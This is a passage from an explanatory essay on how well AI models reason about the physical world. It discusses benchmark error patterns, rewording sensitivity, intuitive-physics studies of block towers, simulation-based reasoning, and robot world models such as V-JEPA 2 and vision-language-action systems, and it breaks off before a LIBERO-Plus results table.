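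Any model that makes errors will score lower on whole families than on single answers, because it has to be right 16 times, so the gap between the two scores doesn't require a special defect that makes models unreliable at everything. Astra's errors are unevenly spread. It seems close to perfect on about 125 of the families and has real trouble with about ten. A user who knows these weak spots can avoid them, which wouldn't be possible if the errors were random. But asking the same question again is a poor check, because an answer that was wrong once is much more likely than average to be wrong again.

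Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates add up when a model has to complete many steps. A model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time would fail a task with 23 independent steps more often than it succeeded. But because errors cluster, a long task that avoids a model's weak spots should go better than the average suggests, and one that repeatedly depends on counting objects in photographs should go much worse.

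### How people compare

Even people get some of these simple questions wrong. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, lower than any of the top five models, even though the selection of questions favoured people. DeepMind kept a seed question only if at least three of four raters had answered it correctly. If every question met that standard, an average of 90.8 percent means that more than a third of the questions had one wrong answer among the four raters.

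The comparison is inexact because the human figure appears to cover only the seed questions, while the models also answered the variants, and because the raters didn't have to answer each question four times. If the raters' errors were independent, their family score would be about 21 percent (0.908¹⁶). Their real score would probably be higher because people's errors cluster too, although someone who miscounts the mugs in haste may well count them correctly on a second look. The exam shows that the best models still make some mistakes that most people don't, but without a human score for whole families, it can't show that people are more consistent.

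### Errors in seeing

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31 percent of them and miscounted objects in 23 percent (Rojas). This is partly because 316 of the 544 prompts contain images. But even if every other error came from the text-only prompts, a model would still have been about twice as likely to answer incorrectly when a prompt had an image.

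Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A model that loses its place in a sequence of symbols can go back through it one step at a time. Mistakes about a picture are harder to correct this way because the model works from numbers the network computed from the image patches. If those numbers don't clearly separate two overlapping mugs, reasoning for longer won't help the model tell them apart.

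The result fits Fei-Fei Li's complaint that turning images into a sequence of tokens makes it hard to count the chairs in a room. It also fits the simpler explanation that captions rarely mention details such as how many mugs are steaming, so models get little practice at them. The scores alone don't show whether the cause is poor design or poor training data.

The exam measures what multimodal models can do alone, without tools such as web search or code. A text-only model could not attempt 58 percent of the questions because they require images, but images also cause most of the multimodal models' errors. A model that could run code might crop and enlarge the neon sign before reading it.

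Few of the errors concern how the physical world behaves. Only four families, or 16 of the 544 prompts, test physical common sense, such as what gravity does or whether a hidden object still exists. Failing one family would lower the physical score by 25 percentage points. Another eight prompts test cause and effect. A high overall score is therefore little evidence that a model can predict physical events, such as whether stacked blocks will fall.

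### Rewording a question and asking it again

The variants in Humanity's First Exam change objects and layouts, so their correct answers can differ. In October, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, tested questions reworded without changing the meaning, as in "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" A language model wrote the new versions, and other models checked that they were equivalent. People who reviewed about a thousand pairs agreed with the checks at least 97 percent of the time.

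For each question, the researchers measured the share of wordings that a model answered correctly, which they call accessibility, *A*. If *k* wordings are picked at random, the chance that the model gets all of them right is *A*ᵏ, and the chance that it gets at least one right is 1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ. Averaging these chances over all the questions can distinguish models with the same ordinary score. For example, two models could both average 80 percent, one by answering every question correctly in 80 percent of its wordings, and the other by answering 80 percent of the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none. With five wordings per question, the first model would get all five right for only 33 percent of the questions, compared with 80 percent for the second, but it would get at least one right for nearly every question.

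The table gives the results for the median model on four existing tests, with between 18 and 21 models per test.

| Test | Original wording correct | Every wording correct | At least one wording correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94% | 78% | 98% |
| Calls to software tools (BFCL) | 74% | 58% | 84% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 71% | 46% | 87% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 49% | 19% | 77% |

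Some of this variation could be chance, because a model may give different answers to the same question. To check, the researchers had four models answer 402 questions, each in seven wordings and five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, correctness varied more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. On questions about common misconceptions, for instance, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2 percent when it changed. In the one exception, the model got only about 1 percent of the questions right, so its correctness had little room to vary.

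This sensitivity to phrasing counts against the idea that a model simply looks up one stored picture of the facts and reports it, since phrasing would then matter little. It fits the "bag of heuristics" explanation better, because different phrases could trigger different rules of thumb. But a network could also contain the right fact and fail to retrieve it from some phrasings, just as the taxi network had the right map but sometimes lost track of its position.

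Moving up to the next larger model in the same family raised the average share of school mathematics problems solved in every wording from 68 to 81 percent. When Faghih and colleagues switched on reasoning in six Qwen3 models, that share rose from 71 to 78 percent in mathematics but fell from 52 to 41 percent on academic subjects, where ordinary accuracy dropped by only three points.

The test that compared rewording a question with repeating it used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 Mini and two small open models, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The exact percentages have probably improved since. The method would still be worth applying to the newest models, because running the same prompt several times, as DeepMind did, misses some of the inconsistency people will notice when they phrase a question in their own way.

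### Describing gravity and recognising it

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) goes further than rewording and removes the words from 52 school physics concepts, including gravity, buoyancy and the reflection of light. Emily Bender and others introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that repeats words according to how they occur together, without understanding them. The paper tests whether models that can explain a concept can also recognise it in an unfamiliar form.

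In the easy half of the PHYSICO test, models read a Wikipedia definition with the concept's name blanked out and chose the name from four options. GPT-3.5 got 97 percent right and GPT-4 got 95 percent. Human reviewers found no factual errors in either model's own descriptions of the concepts.

The hard half used small grids of coloured squares. Each problem had three pairs of grids, each showing a situation before and after a change, and the model again chose among four concepts. For gravity, one pair shows an apple dropping from a tree. Harder pairs show an object following the curve of a thrown ball, or an effect that weakens with the square of the distance. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking all scored roughly 40 percentage points below people.

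Unfamiliarity with grids doesn't seem to explain the gap. Yu and colleagues gave models worked examples in the same format, and trained some of them on such grids, but neither helped much. The result resembles the orbit experiment, in which general models could state Newton's law but did not recognise it in a list of numbers. However, the grids also test whether a model can interpret a few coloured squares as an apple and the bottom of the grid as the ground, so a model that understands how apples fall could still fail at the analogy.

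The models in that study are also about two years old. Newer ones have become very good at working out the rules of unfamiliar visual puzzles, as the scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, and would probably close much of the gap. But even a perfect score on PHYSICO would only require choosing the word "gravity" from four options after seeing where the apple landed, which is a separate skill from predicting where it will land.

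## Judging block towers with language models and simulation programs

Whether a stack of blocks will fall depends on how far each block overhangs the one below, and a centimetre can change the outcome. Asking about a tower therefore tests prediction more directly than asking about the word "gravity". Psychologists have also long studied how people judge whether towers will fall, so researchers can compare language models with a fairly detailed account of how people do it.

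### How people seem to judge a tower

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people run something like a video game's physics engine in their heads. Their model rebuilds the scene in three dimensions and simulates what happens over the next moment. It repeats this several times with small random changes and counts how often the tower falls. *Inferring Mass In Complex Scenes* (2016) explains that the random changes represent imprecise perception and incomplete knowledge of the scene. The physics is also approximate, because the model calculates motion in small steps instead of solving Newton's equations exactly.

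A tower might have three equal blocks, each 10 centimetres wide, with the middle block 3 centimetres to the right of the bottom one and the top block another 3 centimetres to the right. Blocks tip over when their combined centre of mass passes the edge of the block supporting them, which here is 5 centimetres from that block's centre. The upper two blocks have their combined centre of mass (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5 centimetres to the right of the bottom block's centre, so the tower stands with half a centimetre to spare.

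Nobody can see the positions that precisely. Suppose a viewer's estimate of where each upper block sits is typically off by 1 centimetre. Four simulations might then look like this, with positions in centimetres to the right of the bottom block's centre:

| Middle block | Top block | Centre of the upper two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 5.6 | 4.5 | Stands |
| 2.6 | 5.2 | 3.9 | Stands |
| 3.9 | 6.8 | 5.35 | Both upper blocks fall |
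| 2.1 | 7.3 | 4.7 | Top block falls off the middle one |

Over many simulations, this tower falls about 30 percent of the time. Someone who ran only ten might count three falls and conclude that the tower will probably stand. An exact physics calculation would return only "stands", without the doubt people feel about such a tower.

Battaglia and colleagues used this one model to fit the results of five experiments, including some illusions and biases. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) stresses that the model needs no training on towers. The same simulation can also predict whether more red or more yellow blocks will fall if somebody bumps the table, and it matches people's answers to that question almost as well.

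The main rival theory is that people apply rules learned from experience. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* (2024) gives the example of someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall from a table and expects a half-supported plate to fall too. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) reports that people's predictions match noisy simulations on a variety of tasks, but allows that sufficiently general rules might match them equally well. This debate among psychologists is much like the one among AI researchers about world models and bags of heuristics.

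### Early multimodal models on towers, collisions and intentions

*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on tasks that psychologists had designed for people. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4V, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and three small open models, Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2. The final version of the study appeared in January 2025, but the newest model it tested dates from February 2024.

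The tower test used 100 photographs of two to four coloured wooden blocks. The models had little trouble naming the background colour, but only GPT-4V and Claude 3 were good at listing the colours of the blocks from top to bottom. GPT-4V was slightly better than chance at judging whether the tower was stable, and no other model was clearly better than chance. GPT-4V's answers accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in people's judgments, compared with 35 percent for the average human answer.

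People judged the towers correctly only 65.6 percent of the time, so a model that matched their judgments perfectly would still misjudge about a third of the towers. Most of the research on this topic measures how closely models agree with people rather than how accurately they judge the world.

GPT-4V's success with colours shows that it could make out the blocks, but not that it could measure them, because a model can name a block's colour without knowing where its edge is. GPT-4V may therefore have failed because it couldn't measure the blocks, rather than because it misunderstood the physics.

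Other tasks tested causal reasoning. In one, the models estimated how many red blocks would fall if somebody removed a grey one from a pile, and GPT-4V and Fuyu came close to human accuracy. But when the models had to rate the grey block's responsibility for holding up the others, Fuyu and Claude 3 answered 100 out of 100 for every picture, and Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2 always answered 50. In another task, the models were shown two colliding balls and had to judge whether one would have gone through a gate if the other had not been there, and GPT-4V gave the same answer every time.

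The models did worst at inferring intentions. In one set of drawings, a blue figure pushed or pulled boxes while a red figure tried to reach a star, and the task was to judge whether blue was helping or hindering red. People agreed closely with one another, but the best model's ratings accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in people's ratings. Claude 3's ratings tended slightly in the opposite direction from people's.

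The researchers limited Claude 3 to three to six tokens per answer, and GPT-4V to a single token on the tasks about intentions, so neither model could reason step by step before answering, which current models usually do. The results are best read as a starting point for measuring progress.

### How closely newer models match people

In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a much larger scale. They collected 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning from 100 papers and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Many of the questions, such as who deserves the blame for an accident, have no right answer, so CogGym scores models on how closely they agree with people. Its main measure is the share of the variation in people's average answers that a model's average answers account for. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how well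 one group of people's answers would predict another's.

| Format | Best model | Random answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest in all three formats. Its weakest topic was physical reasoning, where it averaged 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video.

In one experiment, people and models saw an object under a cloth and chose which of two uncovered objects it was. Of 29 people, 97 percent chose the bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose the table in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 in nine. Gemini's explanation was that the cloth outlined a flat surface with four legs. It treated the outline of the cloth as the outline of the object, whereas people seem to consider how cloth settles over a shape. Wu and colleagues picked this example because the failure was severe, so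 it is not typical.

Limited evidence suggests that when models and people disagree, the models are not more accurate. In the 11 experiments that recorded accuracy, people averaged 79 percent and Gemini 73 percent, and Gemini agreed with people more closely in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Poor data doesn't explain the disagreement either. When the researchers repeated 15 experiments with new participants, the new answers accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the original ones, while Gemini's answers accounted for 62 percent.

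Larger models matched people better, but progress was much slower than in mathematics and programming. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because developers can easily generate mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, while human judgments of blame or likelihood can't be checked this way. That is plausible for blame but explains less about towers, since anyone can check whether a tower fell.

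Models' answers also vary less than people's. When asked the same question repeatedly, GPT-5.2 showed 72 percent of the variability among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38 percent and Claude Opus about 10 percent. In a number game, for example, participants saw 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether the same hidden rule was likely to produce 41. Two of the 11 people said yes, while every model said yes every time because all the numbers were odd.

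A model's repeated answers thus vary little, more like one person's answers than a group's, which matters for anyone simulating survey respondents. Asking the model to predict the whole spread of people's answers helps. This reduced Gemini's typical error on text experiments from 0.29 to 0.11, where 0 is a perfect match.

### From a description to a simulation

In CogGym, the models answered from a prompt and had no physics engine. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2023) had already tried giving models a physics engine in *Grounded physical language understanding with probabilistic programs and simulated worlds*. They wrote 64 descriptions of red and yellow blocks on a table. For each description, about 40 people rated from 1 to 7 whether a hard bump would knock more red or more yellow blocks onto the floor.

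Their system uses a probabilistic program, which is computer code that describes a situation with uncertain quantities and can be run to work out what is likely. Suppose the description mentions one tall stack of yellow blocks on the left edge of the table and no red blocks on the right edge. The system then works as follows:

1. A program written by the researchers generates random tables. Each table has between one and eight stacks, and each stack has a random colour, height and position.
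2. Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code, translates each part of the description into a condition. The first becomes "the number of stacks that are yellow, tall and on the left edge equals 1". The second becomes "the number of red stacks on the right edge equals 0".
3. The program discards every table that breaks a condition, and continues until it has ten that fit.
4. A physics engine hits each of the ten tables with a fast-moving object and counts the blocks on the floor.
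5. The program converts the outcomes into a rating. If more yellow blocks fell from nine of the ten tables, the rating is 0.9 × 6, rounded to 5, plus 1. That makes 6, or "very likely more yellow".

The researchers chose ten tables because earlier work estimated that people run 5 to 13 mental simulations for such questions. The description doesn't specify what height counts as "tall" or what else is on the table, so the ten tables differ, and the final rating reflects that uncertainty.

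For comparison, Codex also rated the descriptions without the program. The table shows how much of the variation in people's average ratings each method accounted for. Harder descriptions combined more kinds of information, such as number, position and height.

| Method | All | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with the simulation | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Codex alone | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
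| Codex alone, shown ten human answers | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

Codex alone matched people's ratings reasonably well when the description was simple, but its ratings had almost no relation to theirs when the description was complicated. The simulation's agreement with people fell much less, because handling another condition only requires discarding more simulated tables.

The researchers checked the ten descriptions on which the system differed most from people and found only one translation error, where Codex took "several" to mean "more than one". Some differences arose because the system ran only ten simulations. If half the blocks are red and half are yellow, people see at once that the odds are even, but ten random simulations seldom split evenly. People also assumed that the edges of the table mattered when a description mentioned them, and treated the blocks there as more important.

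This is the right comparison for testing Tenenbaum's view, and the simulator clearly helped. But Codex alone had to give its rating without reasoning first, and it is now a very old model. The researchers had also supplied the physics, the random tables and the meaning of "tall", so Codex only had to translate.

### Writing a new program for each situation

A program written for blocks can't predict a boat race. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model write a new program for each situation. They call this design a model synthesis architecture.

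Tenenbaum uses a team race as an example. Val and Gale lose to Sam and Kay, and then Val and Harper beat Sam and Ness. The questions are how strong Sam is and how hard Sam tried in the first race.

The language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, first turns the results and questions into lines of code containing names that aren't yet defined, such as "effort level in race". Llama then writes down background knowledge in plain English, such as that strength varies widely, that stronger athletes may try harder and that a team's speed is the average of its members' speeds. It also lists which quantities depend on which. From these notes it writes the complete program, which generates imaginary tournaments, discards those with the wrong results and looks at how strong Sam is in the rest.

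This design has an advantage when somebody adds an unexpected fact. One participant proposed that Avery had caught a stomach virus between rounds but was competing anyway. A program written in advance would not account for the virus, but Llama can add a rule that illness slows an athlete down. In its program for a similar case, a pulled shoulder muscle, Llama gave the injury a 5 percent chance of happening in any match and reduced the athlete's strength by 30 percent afterwards.

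To illustrate such a rule with invented numbers, suppose Avery is equally likely to be strong or weak. When healthy, a strong Avery loses 20 percent of races and a weak one 80 percent. When ill, a strong Avery loses 70 percent and a weak one 95 percent. The program starts with 100 imaginary tournaments in which Avery is strong and 100 in which Avery is weak, then keeps those that match the observed result. If Avery loses while healthy, it keeps 20 tournaments with a strong Avery and 80 with a weak one, so the chance that Avery is strong falls to 20 percent. If Avery loses while ill, it keeps 70 and 95, and the chance falls only to 42 percent because the illness explains much of the loss. The program also uses the remaining tournaments to predict the next race, so its answers about Avery's strength and the likely winner are consistent.

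The researchers compared these programs' answers with people's judgments about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons. Overall, the programs' answers were about as close to people's as two groups of people's answers were to each other, though people's answers were rather noisy. Llama alone was usually further from people's answers, whether it answered directly or reasoned in writing first, but it did about as well as the programs on biathlons.

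The programs had their largest lead in the experiment with unexpected facts, such as injuries, lack of sleep and energy drinks. Llama on its own tended to give too much weight to upsets. If a fast runner lost once to a slower one, Llama sometimes rated the slower runner as faster, despite all the other results.

That experiment was small, with 20 people judging nine stories. The system struggled with remarks such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers gave it ready-made code for "before" and "after". It could recombine the parts in its example programs, but it was poor at inventing new ones.

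### Language as one part of a reasoning system

From this work, Tenenbaum concludes that language models should serve as models of language use within a reasoning system, not as the whole system. He relies on a distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is command of the rules needed to produce and interpret sentences. Functional competence is the ability to combine language with other kinds of thinking, such as causal reasoning or understanding other people. Even GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, can predict the responses of the brain's language system and where readers slow down. Tenenbaum and his colleagues take this as evidence that language models capture formal competence but fall far short on functional competence.

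Tenenbaum also points out that mice find their way around and handle objects without language, and that children have some grasp of the physical world before they can talk. In his view, thinking comes first and language extends it, so current AI has the order backwards because it starts from language and adds everything else as a tool. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand et al., 2023) describes the alternative approach that the block program uses. Tenenbaum expects that much smaller language models would be enough for this approach, since they would only have to understand the language.

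The claim about functional competence is hard to reconcile with the mathematics that language models did in 2026. Functional competence includes logical reasoning, and a model that settles open problems in topology is very capable of that. Tenenbaum has stronger evidence that this ability is uneven. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 answered every question correctly on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students, but scored less than 75 percent on a contest for third and fourth graders. The remaining errors on Humanity's First Exam are a milder example of this unevenness.

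A more practical reply is that language models no longer need people to build a reasoning system around them. A model with tools can write a simulation, run it and use the result. Tenenbaum himself expects coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code to cut the time needed to program such simulations from weeks to a day or less. If that works, his opponents will have been right that a language model can direct the process. But the model would still need a simulation to answer accurately, as Tenenbaum argues, so it would not be working alone.

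It is less certain that a model will detect when a problem needs a simulation, since general models failed to identify Newton's law in the orbit experiment. Wong, Collins and colleagues expect the leading reasoning models to give better answers on their own and write better programs, but did not test any. An informative experiment would give a late-2026 model the same towers and races, with and without the ability to run code, and record how often it ran a simulation.

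Tenenbaum's case is also weak because it covers only one table of coloured blocks, three sports and a few similar domains. He calls the work on physics very preliminary and acknowledges that people had written at least part of the code in every domain where the predictions were very good. He also contrasts the success of the block program with the failure of multimodal models on photographs of towers, but the two tasks are quite different. The block program's task describes in words that a stack is tall and stands at the edge, while the multimodal models have to estimate height and position from the photograph.

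A physics engine's predictions depend heavily on accurate measurements. In the three-block tower, a system that placed the top block 1.5 centimetres too far to the right would put the upper two blocks' centre of mass at 5.25 centimetres, and an exact engine would predict a collapse every time. Adding random variation would make the prediction less certain, but only if the variation were about as large as the system's real errors. Simulating a kitchen would require much more code to handle cloth, liquids and other people. Some robot developers try to avoid writing that code by training a simulator on video.

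## Controlling robots with language models and with models learned from video

Cloth and liquids are hard to simulate in code, but millions of hours of video show how they behave. Yann LeCun wants AI systems to learn physics mainly from such video. In November 2026 he repeated his case against language models by comparing the amount of text they train on with the amount of visual information a small child takes in.

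### The four-year-old and the internet

A token takes about 3 bytes to store, according to the figures that IT之家 reported, so LeCun's estimate for nearly all the public text on the internet works out as follows:

20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries 2 megabytes a second:

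16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes, though a person would need thousands of years to read that much text.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes measure storage rather than information. A child who stares at the bedroom ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by this count, enough to store more than 20,000 novels, but hardly any of it is new after the first few seconds. LeCun's own models also discard many of the bytes he counts. By design, they learn to ignore details of a video that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

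The two totals are also nearly equal, yet the abilities of a language model and a four-year-old plainly differ. This comparison is therefore better evidence that the kind of data matters than that text is too scarce. It doesn't show that visual data is the kind that matters, though, since people born blind receive none of it and still develop human intelligence.

LeCun's group at Meta has in effect tested whether more video is enough. Its V-JEPA 2 model learned from over a million hours of video, more than 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake. The model can slowly move a cup across a table, but it can do far less than a four-year-old.

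Unlike the model, a child can control what happens next. For example, a toddler who drops a spoon from a high chair can drop it again, harder. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, argue that animals build their world models through such interaction. Like Tenenbaum, they think current AI has the order backwards because it starts from language. They also note that some of the brain's navigation circuits are organised before an animal has explored anything, so counting the bytes received since birth leaves out what evolution supplied. The paper supports LeCun's view that text is the wrong place to start, but a model that only watches video hasn't interacted with anything either.

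### Turning a language model into a robot controller

A vision-language-action model starts as a multimodal language model. Developers then train it on recordings of robots performing tasks, many of them controlled by people, so that it can take a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and output the robot's next movement.

RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, treats movements as if they were words. If a gripper can move up to 13 centimetres left or right in one step, developers can divide that range into 256 intervals of about a millimetre, each with its own token. Token 128 then means "stay", and token 180 means "move about 5 centimetres to the right". The model can learn to move the arm the same way it learned to write, by predicting the next token.

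Many newer models have a separate action module instead. *MMaDA-VLA* (2026) explains that this module outputs movements as continuous numbers and can run at a different speed from the language model, so the arm can correct its course more often. π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, use such a module. Their module starts with random movements and refines them in several steps into a smooth path.

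In other systems, a language model decides what to do next and a vision-language-action model carries it out. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, give Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 and the robots of the company Figure as examples, and note that the language models in these robots are much smaller than the best available. When the task is unloading a dishwasher or folding clothes, the robots are limited by how well they move, and a better planner would make little difference. That fits LeCun's complaint that language has turned out to be the easy part.

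Robots still benefit from starting with a language model. Google DeepMind reported that RT-2 succeeded in 62 percent of situations it had not been trained on, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, RT-1, which had no comparable training on text and images from the web. When told to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2 chose a toy dinosaur. Robot recordings alone are unlikely to have taught it that dinosaurs are extinct, and no one could realistically collect enough recordings to cover everything people might ask for.

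Training on web pages helps less with movement. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, reports the argument that these models learn what objects are from captioned images, but learn physics only from recordings of robot actions. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) describes how models that understand an instruction don't reliably execute it, whether they output tokens, continuous numbers or a mixture. For example, a robot might correctly identify a glass and have learned that glass breaks, but still squeeze it too hard.

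### Predicting a summary of what comes next

A vision-language-action model goes directly from what the camera shows to a movement. It is what roboticists call a policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the difference between a policy and a world model in terms of what each predicts:

policy: P(action | events so far, task)

world model: P(next observation | events so far, action)

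The second line doesn't include the task. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, considers this a major advantage because a system that has learned how the world responds to its actions can reuse that knowledge for a new task. For example, a robot that can predict how a cup slides needs no new demonstrations to move the cup to the left instead of the right, although it does need a way to search for a push that will move it there.

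One way to build a world model is to train a network to predict the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel. LeCun objects that the network then uses much of its capacity on irrelevant details it can't predict. For example, it can predict the path of a car driving past a meadow, but not the movement of each blade of grass. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of the scene instead.

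Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained the best-known example. They took a video clip, *y*, and hid parts of it to make an incomplete clip, *x*. An encoder, *E*, turned the visible parts into lists of numbers. A second network, the predictor *P*, then had to work out the numbers for the hidden parts. Training minimised

‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y) ‖₁

Δ is the predictor's input specifying which parts are missing, and Ē(y) is the encoding of the full clip. The double bars mean adding up the differences, ignoring their signs. If the predictor gives (0.2, 0.9) and Ē(y) is (0.3, 0.7), the penalty is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

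If the encoder produced the same numbers for every clip, every prediction would be perfect but useless. To prevent this, Ē is a slowly changing average of recent versions of the encoder, and training never adjusts it directly.

At this stage the model can fill in gaps in a video, but it has no information about what a robot's movements do. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on video of a robot arm, along with the arm's position and how it moved between frames. To carry out a task, the robot receives a photograph of the desired result. The system looks for a series of movements, a₁ to a_T, that minimises

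‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal ‖₁

where *s* is the position of the arm, *z* is the encoding of the current camera image and z_goal is the encoding of the photograph. In other words, it looks for movements whose predicted result is as close as possible to the goal.

Suppose an encoding had only two numbers and the goal was (4, 2). If the model predicts that moving left leads to (1, 2), moving right to (3, 2) and moving up to (2, 5), the distances from the goal are 3, 1 and 5, so the arm should move right. Real encodings have about 360,000 numbers per image. In the robot tests, the system tried 800 random movements, kept the best ones, tried 800 more like those, and did this for ten rounds. The arm then made the move, the camera took another picture, and the search started again.

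### V-JEPA 2 on two robot arms

The encoder, with about a billion adjustable numbers, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. The part that predicts the effects of actions learned from less than 62 hours of robot video, in four-second clips that included failures as well as successes. Nobody had labelled the clips with the task the arm was meant to do.

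Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model from 2024, which they had trained further on the same collection of robot video. Each model attempted each task ten times per laboratory. The table shows the average success rates.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a given place | 100% | 100% |
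| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

This is impressive for 62 hours of robot video, given that Octo's original training used more than a million recorded robot tasks. But the test is weak evidence against language models, because Octo is small, was not built on a large language model, unlike RT-2, and received its goals as photographs instead of instructions. The test also included only twenty attempts per task.

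V-JEPA 2 also needed a good deal of help. For picking up and placing an object, the researchers gave it three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The model switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. Without the intermediate photographs, it would have had to plan further ahead, and its predictions get worse with every step. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked well. Photographing the desired result in advance is inconvenient for users, and Assran and colleagues suggest connecting such world models to language models so that people can state their goals in words.

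Language-based systems did do worse in another of the paper's tests, which involved predicting what a person would do next. The model was shown a cooking video that stopped one second before the next action and had to predict that action, such as "wash sink". The right action was among V-JEPA 2's top five guesses 39.7 percent of the time, averaged over the different actions. The best earlier system, PlausiVL, which uses a language model with 8 billion adjustable numbers, scored 27.6 percent. Even a V-JEPA 2 encoder with only 300 million scored 32.7 percent. So for predicting the next second of a familiar activity, learning from video seems to give better results with a much smaller model. Accuracy fell when the model had to predict further ahead, and the test covers only kitchens.

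V-JEPA 2 needed an attached language model to answer questions about video. In 2025, the combination set records for models of its size but scored only 44.5 percent on MVP, a test of physical understanding that gives credit only if a model answers correctly for both videos in a pair.

### Realistic video and useful predictions

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a written description and lets a user move through it for a few minutes. Each new frame depends on what the user does, so Genie 3 is a world model in Zhu's sense. In a game, waves only have to look realistic. But a robot pouring tea has to predict where the tea will go if it tilts that particular pot another five degrees, and a beautiful video that shows the tea landing in the wrong place would mislead it.

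In the V-JEPA 2 tests, Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a video generator from the chip company Nvidia, to control the arm. Cosmos had learned from 20 million hours of video, many times more than V-JEPA 2. It moved the gripper to the right place in 80 percent of attempts but never picked up an object and put it elsewhere. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2 completed that task in 80 percent of attempts with a cup and 50 percent with a box.

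Speed probably explains part of the difference. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidates. At Cosmos's rate, moving one cup takes more than an hour. The researchers knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so somebody with more practice might have done better. Still, the result shows that more video and more realistic pictures don't automatically lead to better control.

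Newer tests are designed to measure the usefulness of world models directly. *WorldArena 2.0* tests whether an agent's behaviour improves when it uses a world model's predictions, and includes real robots that pour water and wipe a table. To be useful here, a model has to predict the effects of each action correctly over many steps, since small errors add up.

A world-action model is a faster way to use a video generator. It predicts the coming video and the robot's movements together, so the robot doesn't have to search through hundreds of possible movements. It replaces the language model at the core of a vision-language-action model with a model trained on video. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, which introduced the world-action model DreamZero, argues that vision-language-action models perform well with new objects and instructions but badly with movements they weren't trained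 on. It reports that DreamZero more than doubled performance on new tasks and in new environments.

Nvidia is also promoting this approach. According to the company's *Beyond VLAs*, its Cosmos 3 learned from 348 million videos of things moving and 767 million images, but only 8 million samples of actions. The approach is appealing because video without any record of a robot's actions is much easier to get. Nvidia claims that such models need fewer demonstrations, but that claim deserves some caution because the company sells the chips these models run on.

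The Decoder describes several problems with world-action models. DreamZero makes about seven predictions a second, while ordinary robot controllers run about fifty times a second. Nearly all the models rely on cameras alone, though delicate work and catching a cup also require touch. Researchers also have no way to measure whether the future a model predicts guides its movements. If it doesn't, a sensible predicted video does not guarantee a sensible movement.

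### Comparisons from 2026

LIBERO-Plus tests robot models on simulated household-style tasks in which something has been changed from training. *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists results for three vision-language-action models and for LingBot-VA, which is built on video prediction. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

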